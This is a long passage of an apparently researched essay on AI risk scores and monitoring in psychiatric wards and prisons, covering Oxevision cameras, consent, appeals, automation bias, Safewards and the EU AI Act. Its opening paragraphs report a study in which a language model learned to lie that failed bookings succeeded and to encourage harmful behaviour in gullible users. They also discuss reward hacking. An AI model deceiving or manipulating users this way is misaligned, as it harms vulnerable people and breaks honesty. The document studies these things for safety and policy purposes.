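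*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that designers should control how AI systems influence people's preferences over time. It calls for limits on manipulation and for changes that people can endorse on reflection. It also notes that capacity-based accounts of informed consent distinguish autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or illness. On a locked ward, both coercion and illness may shape a patient's preferences, so staff would still have to judge each case.

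There is some experimental evidence that systems learn to manipulate the people who score them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to earn approval from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the users who would reward it. Even when only 2 per cent of users would do so, the model learned to recognise them and treated the rest normally.

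Extra safety training did little to stop this. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues deliberately made the vulnerable ones gullible, so the experiment doesn't show how often real patients would be manipulated. But it suggests that a ward chatbot rewarded when patients stop asking for the doctor might learn to tell the woman that the doctor already has her message.

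### Limiting what the system can do

Designers can also restrict the system's actions instead of perfecting its objective. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) calls a measure unhackable if raising it can never reduce performance on the true goal. The paper proves that when a system may follow any policy, including random mixtures, a measure is unhackable only if either the measure or the goal scores every policy the same. When the system is limited to a fixed list of policies, useful unhackable measures always exist, but a designer still has to find one.

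In the worked example, software that could only fix the causes of refusals would do no harm, even if it were rewarded for lowering the raw count. A hospital could let it suggest an earlier dose, a visit from the pharmacist or a quicker appointment with the doctor. These suggestions would do little about the 40 refusals that come from symptoms, and a manager with a target might soon ask why the ward still had 82 refusals a month.

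## Refusing, contesting and overriding the system

The fourth premise was that staff review and appeals do not reliably correct a system's mistakes. A patient might try to stop or correct a mistake by refusing to take part or appealing against the result, and a nurse might disregard the result. The fullest public record of patients trying to refuse monitoring software on a ward involves a camera.

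### A camera in the bedroom

Oxevision is a camera system that staff on psychiatric wards use to monitor patients in their bedrooms. Its maker, Oxehealth, has renamed both itself and the product LIO. The Lampard Inquiry (2026), a public inquiry into the deaths of mental health patients in Essex between 2000 and 2023, heard how it works. An infrared-sensitive camera sits high in a corner of the room. A nurse stands outside the door with a tablet, opens a clear picture of the patient, checks that the patient is not moving, and records a pulse and breathing rate.

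The software also alerts staff to activity such as lingering in a doorway, getting out of bed, spending more than three minutes in the bathroom and having a second person in the room, according to the Lampard Inquiry's *Transcript of Hearing 14 October 2025* (2025). It does not alert them to an abnormal pulse.

Oxevision monitors safety. It doesn't optimise compliance, count refused tablets, give anyone a risk score or choose what staff do next. But according to figures the inquiry heard, it is used by about half of the NHS's mental health trusts, the public bodies that run psychiatric hospitals in England. Their experience shows what can happen when a patient objects to software the hospital has already bought.

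Managers had financial reasons to want the system. In a 2019 business case that lists the manufacturer as a co-author, one trust expected savings from fewer enhanced observations and less use of temporary staff. Williamson (2026) reported in *NHS Trust Spent Millions on Controversial ‘Spy Camera’ Tech* that an NHS trust spent over £2.4m on the system despite an internal report of major problems with it.

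### What happened to people who said no

Trusts have treated refusals very differently. Hunt's *A private spy on the ward* describes a detained patient, Eliza, who told staff she did not consent to the filming. They seemed baffled, and told her she couldn't opt out and that they didn't need her consent. Some trusts took admission to the ward as implicit consent, according to *Prospect*. By contrast, Oxford Health's patient leaflet, *Oxevision camera sensors and the care in your room*, offers a choice between the camera and checks by staff. Camden and Islington's trust in London suspended the system after one patient formally complained of "covert surveillance", according to Mad in America's *NHS Trusts Criticized Over System That Films Mental Health Patients* (2021), which quotes *The Guardian*.

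The most detailed official finding concerns a woman known as Miss B, who was an inpatient in Essex. In spring 2026 the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which handles complaints that the NHS has not resolved, partly upheld her complaint. According to *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts* (Williamson, 2026), the ombudsman found that the trust had not sought her consent, told her enough about the camera or turned it off when asked. The trust had also kept too few records to explain how staff were using the system in her care. The ombudsman found that the camera had made her anxiety and fear worse, and told the trust to pay her £925.

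The trust then carried out a rapid review, which gave its board the choice of pausing the system or keeping it with immediate controls. The trust now leaves the camera off unless the patient gives informed consent, according to *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026), a summary by Stop Oxevision, a patient-led group that campaigns against the system. One woman's objection therefore helped to change the rules for the whole trust, but the change came too late to help her as an inpatient.

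### Whether the camera keeps people safe

A patient who refuses camera monitoring may be giving up protection. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services in England, paid for *Exploring evidence regarding vision-based monitoring in inpatient mental health units* (2025), a review of 68 documents supplemented by 11 interviews. Self-harm in bedrooms fell by 44 per cent in relative terms on wards with the cameras, and incidents involving ligatures fell by 48 per cent, but most of this evidence came from one study. One trust also reported 26 per cent less restraint on four intensive care wards.

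The systematic review *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives* found nine studies of Oxevision. Eight of them reported conflicts of interest, and the review rated the same eight as low quality.

The manufacturer told Williamson that the system had flagged 935 ligature incidents and 436 episodes of self-harm on the Essex wards. Some of those alerts may have saved lives. The totals don't show how many of these incidents the staff would have found on their next round, or how many the camera missed.

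Patients can also move out of the camera's view. One told Prospect about sleeping under a desk to avoid it. Another, in NSUN's *Surveillance is not 'safety'*, describes turning to food and exercise as self-harm while under the camera. NSUN is a network led by people who have used mental health services. A bedroom camera would not flag a meal skipped in the dining room, so a fall in recorded bedroom incidents could overstate how much patients have improved.

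But some patients prefer the camera. Dewa, Broyd and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 patients and 12 staff at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, for *A service evaluation of passive remote monitoring technology*, the only study that the systematic review rated as high quality. Most of the patients said they had no choice about how staff monitored them, but most preferred the camera to the physical checks every 15 minutes, when staff shone torches through the window and woke them. The researchers interviewed only patients who had capacity to consent and could safely be left with an interviewer, so people too distressed to take part may have felt differently.

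### Guidance without much force

NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care* (February 2025) tells hospitals always to seek consent from patients who have capacity, never to apply a technology to a whole ward as a blanket measure, and to write down how each patient can withdraw consent. If a patient lacks capacity and nobody else can lawfully consent, staff must decide what is in the patient's best interests and record how they decided.

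CQC's *Digital contactless patient monitoring technologies in mental health in-patient services*, an August 2025 guide for inspectors, sets a lower standard for detained patients. Hospitals should consider their "views", whereas for everyone else inspectors look for consent or a best-interests assessment. A hospital could consider Eliza's views and still leave the camera on. The guide does rule out covert use, and says hospitals shouldn't use the technology to cut staff numbers.

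NSUN called the NHS England principles unenforceable because trusts face no consequences for ignoring them. That was a fair description of the document, but regulators have since done more. Stop Oxevision's *Whose job is it anyway?* (2026) reports that NHS England referred ten trusts to the CQC, but only after the campaigners had reviewed the trusts' practice themselves. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, is investigating the manufacturer.

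Lawyers for patients and bereaved families have asked the inquiry's chair, Baroness Lampard, to recommend removing the cameras without waiting for her final report. The October 2026 hearings were the last on the subject before she considers that request, according to NSUN's *The Lampard Inquiry, Oxevision, and the risks of for-profit surveillance tech*, and the campaigners were still pressing for it in late October.

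Even the inquiry has struggled to get timely information. The BBC's *Inquiry 'extremely dissatisfied' with health trust* reports that the Essex trust gave lawyers only days to consider "very substantial changes" to its use of the system.

### Did anyone record the objection as a symptom?

No published case seems to show staff recording a patient's objection to Oxevision as a symptom of illness. The nearest thing is a remark by a Broadmoor nurse, who told Dewa and colleagues that "some of these paranoias and suspicions relate to being watched". The nurse was speaking about patients in general and may well have meant it sympathetically.

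The mistake could easily happen, because a complaint about hidden watchers is a textbook sign of psychosis and these patients really did have a camera on the wall. Some Broadmoor staff said they reassured patients that it wasn't recording them all the time. Critics of the study objected that this misdescribed the system. The researchers answered in *A response to “Surveillance is not safety”* (Dewa, Hafferty and colleagues, 2026) that they had to report what staff told them. Williamson reports that the camera films around the clock. If so, a patient who rejected the staff's reassurance and insisted that the camera was always on was right.

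Sophie Alderman, a 27-year-old patient, killed herself in an Essex hospital in 2022. In Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*, her mother says that Sophie's illness contributed to a fear of being spied on, and that there is no clear record of anyone considering how a bedroom camera would affect her. If her mother is right, the staff did not address Sophie's fear, which is a different failure from treating it as illness.

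The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that none exist. Psychiatric notes are confidential, and as of Stop Oxevision's August summary, the inquiry had not disclosed the patient testimonies the group gave it. Staff may also often leave objections unrecorded, as the gaps in Miss B's records suggest. Nobody could use an unrecorded objection to correct the system, although it also couldn't raise the patient's risk score.

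### Whose word counts

A patient who wants to contest a record has to get someone to believe her. Testimonial injustice, a term from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, means giving a person's word less credit than it deserves because of prejudice about who they are. Paul Crichton, Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd argued in *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry* (2017) that psychiatric patients are more exposed to it than people with physical illnesses. One reason is the stereotype that mentally ill people are irrational or dangerous. Another is that doctors tend to trust hard evidence, such as a scan, over what a patient tells them, and a patient on a locked ward has no scan to prove how drowsy a tablet left her.

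Brent Kious, Benjamin Lewis and Scott Kim replied in *Epistemic injustice and the psychiatrist* (2023) that most accusations of this kind are unfounded. Psychiatrists already have a duty to take patients' accounts seriously, and sometimes have good grounds for doubt. A doctor can disbelieve the man who says there is a transmitter in his tablet without wronging him, but a doctor who also ignored his shaking hands would be letting doubt about one claim spread to the whole person. Kious and colleagues would presumably call that bad practice too, and say that psychiatry doesn't need a new term for it.

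Giorgia Pozzi extended the idea to automated scores in two papers published in 2023. Her example was American software that uses prescription records to estimate how likely a patient is to misuse opioids. In 2021 the journalist Maia Szalavitz reported in Wired on a woman with endometriosis whose doctors refused her opioids. Her score was high, apparently because the system had counted drugs prescribed for her dogs. She could explain the error, but the doctors already had a number that seemed more objective than her word. Pozzi argues that such a score can determine, before a patient has spoken, how far doctors will believe her.

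Fricker's definition requires a prejudiced listener, and software has no prejudices in that sense. The definition can still fit a doctor who dismisses the patient's explanation because the score has marked her as a drug-seeker. In a reply to Pozzi, the psychiatrist George Gillett raised the more practical objection that doctors without software also misjudge patients and are not obviously better. A low score could even help a patient whom staff wrongly think dangerous. That defence is stronger for a tool with narrow inputs, like the Violence in Prisons Estimator, than for a model trained on nurses' opinions of the patient.

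### Appeals and how often they succeed

People detained under the Mental Health Act in England can apply to an independent tribunal, which must discharge them if the legal grounds for detention no longer apply. Someone held for assessment should get a hearing within a week of applying. Roughly one hearing in ten has ended in discharge over the past decade or so, according to the CQC's annual figures.

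That figure is a poor measure of how often mistakes are corrected. Doctors discharge many patients after they apply but before the hearing, perhaps sometimes because a hearing is coming, and these cases aren't counted as wins for either side. Many of the patients who lose meet the legal criteria. But a patient's objection to treatment can also count against her, since noncompliance was the most common reason for refusing discharge in the tribunal study that Curk and colleagues cited.

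The tribunal decides about detention and little else. It can't change a dose, switch off a camera or delete "lacks insight" from the notes. Medication has a separate safeguard, but it applies only after the first months of treatment. An independent doctor then has to approve the plan if a detained patient refuses it or lacks capacity. In some years these doctors have changed roughly a quarter of the plans they reviewed, so this is a more promising route than the tribunal for someone whose complaint is about side effects.

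Complaints bodies also send people elsewhere. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Mental health services* summarises a 2025 case in which it would not investigate the decision to detain Miss X, because she could have gone to a tribunal. This was a sensible division of work, since a tribunal can order a release and an ombudsman can't, but it gives a frightened person on a locked ward the added task of finding the right body.

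Data protection law lets people ask an organisation to correct inaccurate information about them. This right works best for plain facts, such as the wrong offence in a prisoner's file. If a patient disputes a nurse's opinion, the hospital can answer that the note accurately records what the nurse thought, and may add the patient's disagreement beside it. A person reading the file would then see both, but a model might have learned from the original entry months earlier, before the disagreement was added.

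Prisoners in England and Wales can complain to the prison and then to the Prisons and Probation Ombudsman, which has upheld about three in ten of the complaints it investigated in recent years. Prisoners still struggle to get errors in their OASys reports corrected. There seem to be no published figures on how often anyone in a prison or hospital has got a risk score changed.

### Whether staff overrule the software

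If the woman on the ward can't refuse the software or get its record of her corrected, she depends on the nurse who reads her score. Hammaad Adam and colleagues ran the experiment closest to her situation (*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 2022). They gave 438 clinicians and 516 other people summaries of calls about men in a mental health crisis, and asked them to send medical help or, only if they feared violence, call the police.

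Without AI advice, the men's race and religion did not measurably affect participants' choices. The researchers then added advice from a deliberately biased model that was more likely to recommend calling the police for Black and Muslim men. Both groups followed the advice, and their decisions became biased. But when the same model only flagged a risk of violence, without recommending an action, participants decided as they had before. This suggests that nurses are freer to use their own judgment when a ward shows them a score than when its protocol turns that score into an instruction.

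Other experiments also find that wrong advice makes clinicians less accurate. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing trouble, and their accuracy fell from 73 per cent to about 62 per cent when a biased model advised them. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on hardly helped. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Those shown chatbot advice with planted errors scored 73 per cent on diagnosis, compared with 85 per cent for those shown advice without them. All three experiments used written cases, whereas a nurse who has known a patient for weeks has more information to weigh against the software's advice.

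Research on workload does not clearly show that tired and busy staff defer more to software. David Lyell and colleagues (2018) had 120 medical students prescribe drugs in simple and complicated cases with help from software that was sometimes wrong. The students who missed errors because the software had missed them reported less mental effort than the others, so they seem to have relaxed rather than been overwhelmed. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied real alerts in American primary care and found that doctors became less likely to accept a reminder as they received more of them.

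Both habits appear in the evidence about Oxevision. Campaigners told the inquiry that staff relied on the cameras instead of checking on patients in person. Elise Sebastian also died in Essex, and her family's lawyer says that staff muted the alerts and left her alone for nearly 30 minutes. A system that alerts staff whenever someone spends more than three minutes in a bathroom will produce a lot of alerts.

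Ignoring a machine can be reasonable. If most warnings are false alarms, a nurse who dismissed them all would usually be right, but would miss every attack the software had predicted. The Dutch nurses who disregarded their algorithm knew their patients, and no rule required them to act on it. In Catalonia, prison staff formally use a risk tool called RisCanvi in their decisions, and the newspaper La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that they departed from its result in only about 3 per cent of cases. Such close agreement might mean that the tool is good, that disagreeing takes effort, or that staff adjust their answers to its questions until they get the result they want, much as one Dutch team did with its checklist.

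Prison staff in England face a similar choice when they confirm or override the security category that software recommends for a prisoner. The Prison Reform Trust points out that governors must appoint a manager to check these decisions for bias, but that nothing indicates how the manager will get the skills to do so.

Overriding a risk score does not necessarily help the person assessed. In Ontario, Stephen Wormith and colleagues (2012) found that officers who overrode a risk assessment usually raised the person's risk level, and that the changed ratings predicted reoffending less well than the originals. A prisoner with a low score who is known for arguing might do better if the officer kept the original rating.

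## Safeguards in measurement, design and law

Several safeguards could help prevent a justified objection from being treated as a symptom or a risk. Staff could record the objection differently, developers could keep it out of the training data, hospitals could limit what a risk score leads to, and courts could let people challenge the score. Researchers have tested few of these ideas on AI systems. The best evidence comes from programmes that changed how staff behaved without using software.

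### What staff record

A developer could leave all complaints, and refusals with a stated reason, out of the training target so that the model does not learn to predict objections as if they were harm. But a model that predicts assaults can still use complaints to make its predictions, so the developer would have to remove complaints from the inputs too. HMPPS did this in effect by counting only assaults.

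This depends on somebody writing down the reason for a refusal. A hurried nurse may leave the box blank, and a developer might then assume the patient had no reason. Treating a blank box as missing information would be safer. A man who believes there is a transmitter in his tablet also has a reason, so his refusal would be excluded too. Excluding it loses little, because his psychiatrist can still read about it in the notes.

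Staff could also record what they did just before an incident. In an invented example, a ward offers 2,000 doses and counts the assaults in the hour after each offer.

| What happened to the dose | Doses | Assaults | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient took it | 1,800 | 36 | 2% |
| The patient refused, and staff left it | 150 | 3 | 2% |
| The patient refused, and staff gave it by force | 50 | 15 | 30% |

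If the records show only whether the patient refused, refusing looks more than four times as dangerous as accepting, with assaults following 18 of 200 refusals, or 9 per cent. The extra column shows that all of the difference comes from the forced doses. It doesn't prove that force caused the assaults, since staff probably use force on the patients who are already most agitated.

Some wards already collect this information. Karlsson, Björkdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Impact of Safewards on Aggression and Coercion*, used an incident form on which staff record what triggered the aggression. Its weakness is that the nurse who fills it in may have been the trigger. A second account from the patient would help, though staff would have to collect it after everyone had calmed down.

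Finally, managers could count coercive measures and unresolved complaints as measures of the institution's performance, not the patient's. Public acute units in Australia already have to report seclusion and physical restraint to a national database, according to *Maximising relational capabilities and minimising restrictive practices in acute mental health units* (Daguman, Yoxall and colleagues, 2025). But sedatives injected as needed are not a formal performance indicator, so a hospital could improve its figures by injecting people instead of secluding them. A hospital could also lower its count of unresolved complaints easily, by closing complaints quickly or discouraging people from making them. Someone outside the hospital would have to check both counts.

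### Safewards

Safewards is a package of ten changes to how nurses treat patients, none of which requires anyone to score a patient. Nurses and patients agree on standards of behaviour that apply to both. Staff say something good about each patient at handover, look out for bad news a patient may be about to receive, and reassure everyone after a frightening incident.

Bowers, James and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing conflict and containment rates on acute psychiatric wards*, tested the package on 31 wards at 15 hospitals in and around London. They chose at random which wards would use it and gave the others a programme to improve staff health, with pedometers and healthy snacks. They told both groups to expect a calmer ward.

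On shifts with at least one incident, "conflict" fell by 15 per cent relative to the control wards. "Containment", which includes coercive measures and close observation, fell by 23.2 per cent. (The original abstract gave 26.4 per cent, which the team corrected in a 2016 *Corrigendum*.) The share of shifts with no incidents did not change significantly.

The nurse in charge was supposed to fill in a form after every shift, even a quiet one, so the researchers could see how much data was missing. Ordinary incident reports can't show this, because a missing report looks the same as a shift without incidents. In the final phase, more than half the forms were missing in both groups of wards. Bowers and colleagues calculated that the result for containment would disappear only if the shifts behind the Safewards wards' extra missing forms had about one more event each. That would be a large unreported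 rise from the average of about 1.3, but it isn't impossible.

It is also unclear how the package worked. Researchers who visited the wards saw signs of only 38 per cent of it in use, although the staff who returned questionnaires put the figure at 89 per cent. Staff attitudes to patients did not improve more than those on the control wards.

The form offers some protection because it counts events by shift and doesn't name the patient, so nobody could use it to give a patient a risk score. But "conflict" includes refusing to eat or drink, along with violence and self-harm. A ward where patients had given up objecting would record less conflict, so the fall in containment is better evidence that patients benefited.

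Later results are mixed. *Alternatives to the Use of Mechanical Restraints*, a review, describes a controlled trial across 44 Australian units in which Safewards reduced seclusion, and another study in which coercion was already falling before the programme began. Karlsson and colleagues followed nine Swedish wards for up to two years and found no significant fall in coercive measures or aggression. The Swedish wards adopted at most five of the ten changes, which may explain the result, though the London wards didn't seem to use much of the package either.

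Daguman and colleagues evaluated a different programme, Safe Steps, which trains nurses to calm people by listening and agreeing on what to do next. Nurses logged what set off each episode and discussed the patterns at monthly meetings. Over a year, three Australian units using Safe Steps had a 35 per cent lower rate of seclusion, restraint and as-needed injections than three comparison units. The researchers found no sign that staff had replaced one kind of coercion with another. But they chose the units partly for their readiness to take part, and the rates went up and down during the year.

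### Collaborative Problem Solving

Collaborative Problem Solving is a method for working with aggressive children, and some units have used it to replace points and levels. Its developers believe outbursts happen because a child has not yet learned certain skills, such as handling frustration or putting a complaint into words. An adult first finds out what is bothering the child, then explains their own concern, and the two look for a solution that suits both.

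The theory could itself pathologize a child, since a girl who shouts because staff cancelled her mother's visit may have a grievance rather than a missing skill. But the method's first step is to ask her, so staff who follow it should find out about the visit.

The best-known study is *Reduction of Restraint and Seclusion Through Collaborative Problem Solving* (2008), by Martin, Krieg and colleagues, which covered 755 children on one American unit. Restraints fell from 263 a year to 7, and seclusions from 432 to 133. Staff injuries rose at first. The study had no comparison group, and a later review, *What are effective strategies for implementing trauma-informed care*, notes that it could not pinpoint what caused the fall.

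Other units have reported similar falls, also from before-and-after comparisons. *Reducing seclusion and restraint in a child and adolescent inpatient area* reports that restrictive events fell significantly while the length of treatment stayed the same. In *Minimizing Seclusion and Restraint in Youth Residential and Day Treatment*, Pollastri, Lieberman and colleagues (2016) describe a success at an agency in Oregon, but one of them, Stuart Ablon, helped develop the method. But in a study of special schools described in *Mapping review of interventions to reduce the use of restrictive practices*, aggression and restraint fell at only one of three sites.

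A fall from 263 restraints to 7 is too large to dismiss as chance, even without a comparison group. It suggests that much of the earlier restraint was avoidable, yet a model trained on that unit's 2003 records would have learned to attribute those restraints to the children. There is much less evidence from care homes, and *Exploring the Safewards Programme to Reduce Restrictive Practices in Residential Aged Care* is only a plan for a pilot.

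### Rules for using a score

If a hospital still wants a score, it can limit what staff do with it. One possible rule would allow a high score to trigger support but never restriction. A nurse could respond by talking to the patient, calling the doctor early or bringing in a colleague, but could not use the score to justify seclusion, forced medication or cancelled leave. Staff could still restrain a patient who was attacking someone, because their reason would be the attack rather than the score.

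Wards do not follow such a rule by default. *Interventions following a high violence risk assessment score* looked at 217 high scores on the DASA, a seven-item checklist, among 64 patients on a Finnish admission ward. Staff responded with 400 measures, most commonly extra medication, seclusion and a focused talk with a nurse. About a quarter were measures that Finnish law allows only for patients detained in hospital, and 63 were seclusions. Some of these patients were no doubt already threatening people, so the study can't show how many seclusions the scores caused.

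The rule could fail without anybody openly breaking it. A nurse who has seen a high score may read an ordinary raised voice as the start of an attack, and record the voice as the reason for seclusion. A hospital could check for this by comparing patients just above the threshold with those just below it. The two groups should behave almost identically, so if staff seclude the higher-scoring group much more often, the score is probably influencing their decisions. "Support" can also be unwelcome, such as a nurse looking in every 15 minutes all night.

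Trials of these systems should count coercion as well as violence, as the Swiss checklist trial did. Otherwise, a system that reduced violence through heavy sedation would appear successful. Researchers should also randomise whole wards rather than individual patients, because a nurse who sees scores for half her patients may change how she treats the others.

To show how a system treats dissent, developers should publish error rates not only by race and sex but also for groups such as people who arrived with the police, people detained against their will and people who have made a complaint. These groups may be too small for reliable figures at one hospital. An easier test would be to take real notes, add a sentence such as "She asked to see the doctor about side effects", and see whether the score rises. A hospital could run this test before using a system on anyone. Huang and colleagues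 tested language models in much the same way.

Patients also need help to find out about a score and challenge it. Most detained patients in England and Wales have a legal right to help from an independent mental health advocate, who can ask to see their records, but prisoners have no equivalent advocate. A hospital could extend the advocate's access to the score, its inputs and what staff did because of it. The advocate would need enough training to spot an error and some way to get it corrected, or the access would achieve little. No published trial seems to have tested this arrangement.

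### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI and classes others as high-risk. Suppliers of high-risk systems must check their training data for bias, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. The main duties were to begin in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The position in December 2026 is roughly as follows.

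| Use of AI | Status | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Reading a patient's or prisoner's emotions from face or voice | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Reading a nurse's or prison officer's emotions at work | Banned, with medical and safety exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
| Predicting violence on a ward, with software that is a medical device needing outside assessment | High-risk | 2 August 2028 |
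| Predicting violence on a ward, with other software | Apparently not listed | No date |

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview shows that the ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and education. A hospital could therefore use such software on patients in a locked ward, though normally not on the nurses.

The Act also bans predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, but this hardly affects prisons. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban does not apply when AI supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. In its examples, the European Commission treats a conviction, or detention on suspicion of an offence, as such a fact. A prison that predicts reoffending from someone's criminal record and violence in custody is therefore using a high-risk system,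 not a banned one.

It is less clear whether the Act treats ward violence scores as high-risk. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers software that decides who is eligible for public healthcare and software for emergency triage, but it doesn't mention predicting what a patient will do on the ward. Such software could still be high-risk if it counts as a medical device, though a supplier might argue that violence is not a disease and that predicting it has no medical purpose. Even if the supplier lost that argument, patients would have no right under the Act to an explanation of an adverse decision, because that right applies only to systems on the Annex III list.

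A system that scored compliance itself might also fall outside the list. *Annex III* includes software that monitors students for cheating in tests or employees for their behaviour, but it has no matching entry for patients or care-home residents. In prisons, the entry on reoffending might not cover a model that predicts whether prisoners will refuse orders, because refusing an order is not usually a crime. A regulator could argue that the model is covered because the same entry includes assessing personality traits.

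Two of the Act's bans might apply instead. One covers social scoring, which includes rating people on their behaviour over time and then treating them worse than that behaviour justifies. A compliance score that led staff to withdraw a patient's garden visits could qualify. The other covers exploiting someone's age or disability to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. That might include a chatbot that learned to talk confused residents out of asking for a doctor. These are interpretations of the text, and no court seems to have tested them in a case about a hospital or prison.

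A supplier that puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties begin can also keep selling the same design without meeting them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but unchanged systems intended for private care homes have no such deadline.

The new regulation does help with one safeguard by letting more suppliers and users of AI process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to find and correct bias. A hospital would then have less reason to say that privacy law prevents it from checking error rates by group. But the regulation doesn't require hospitals that only use a system to make this check.

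By contrast, Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments mostly bought time. If she is right about the burden, some hospitals may go without useful tools. But because of the delay, detained people will wait at least another year for the main protections, and longer where the system is already in use.

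None of this binds British hospitals or prisons, which are outside the EU. England's prison service has an internal alternative, an ethics framework described in the Ministry of Justice's *Principles to Practice* (2025). Staff tried it out on the Violence in Prisons Estimator, and the data scientist in charge said it helped the team reassure partners and plan how to monitor the tool. The framework gives prisoners no way to challenge an estimate.

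### Prison rules in Europe and Canada

The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)5* (2024) covers AI in prisons and probation in all 46 member states, including the United Kingdom. EuroPris' *The Implementation of the Council of Europe Recommendations* (2025) counts 30 principles in it. AgenSIR's *Council of Europe* reports that, under one of them, prisons should use AI only if it contributes to rehabilitation, and it should not replace staff in their daily contact with prisoners. That would rule out a system designed only to keep prisoners quiet. But a prison could claim that obedience is a step towards rehabilitation, as the designers of many older schemes did. Governments also don't have to follow the recommendation, and it doesn't cover psychiatric hospitals or care homes.

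Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences in Canada, went to court because the prison service was assessing him with psychological and risk tools that nobody had shown to work for Indigenous people. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled in his favour. Canadian law requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners is accurate, and the majority held that this includes the results of such tools. The service had known about the concern for years but kept using the tools without checking them.

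This goes further than a right to correct a file, because it applies to the score as well as the facts behind it. It also makes the prison responsible for checking. But the court did not find that the tools were biased, and it rejected Ewert's constitutional claims under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. He won a declaration that the service had broken the law, but he did not win a new assessment. He had first raised his concerns in 2000, 18 years before the ruling.

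### Limits on force

Some laws restrict what staff can do to a person, whatever the person's risk score. American hospitals that take part in Medicare, the federal insurance programme, may restrain or seclude a patient only to protect someone's immediate physical safety, not to discipline or coerce the patient or for the convenience of staff. Doctors also can't write standing orders for restraint or seclusion, and an automatic instruction to seclude anyone above a certain score would closely resemble a standing order.

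There is some evidence that such rules work. *Two-Year Trends in the Use of Seclusion and Restraint* cites a study of four units in which episodes fell by more than half in the three months after federal rules took effect in 1999. The study was small and short, and hospitals were training staff in alternatives during the same period.

The rules are weaker on drugs. In hospitals, a sedative counts as a restraint only if staff use it to control the patient and it isn't a standard treatment for their condition. Nursing homes may not use drugs for discipline or convenience, but may use them to treat medical symptoms. A diagnosis can therefore make a drug lawful, and relabelling an objection as a symptom could remove the protection. Some staff in American nursing homes have already recorded false schizophrenia diagnoses for a much smaller reward than avoiding a ban.

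In 2024 the US health department also adopted a rule on tools that support decisions about patients' care. It required healthcare providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use inputs such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce any risk of discrimination. The rule covers paper checklists as well as AI, so it would include the DASA. But a record of complaints is not one of those inputs. A patient whose score rose because she complained would have to show that the tool discriminated against her on another ground, perhaps her psychiatric disability.

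The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities takes the most sweeping position. Under it, disability can never justify taking away someone's liberty, and health professionals must give disabled people care on the basis of free and informed consent. The committee that monitors the convention concludes that governments should abolish forced psychiatric treatment, even for people doctors consider dangerous. *Digital Futures in Mind*, a report on technology in mental health, discusses the convention as a basis for governing data as well as treatment. It also warns that excessive monitoring can harm people even when the technology works as intended, so a more accurate model would not remove every objection.

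Many governments that have joined the convention reject the committee's reading, and the European Court of Human Rights still allows psychiatric detention under certain conditions. Critics of the committee cite people like the man with the transmitter, who may get much worse if nobody can treat him against his will. The committee's supporters answer that he should get help making his own decisions, and that if nobody can establish what he wants, others should act on their best interpretation of it. Under the committee's reading, staff would have to accept the refusal of the woman on the locked ward even if she lacked capacity or had a bad reason.
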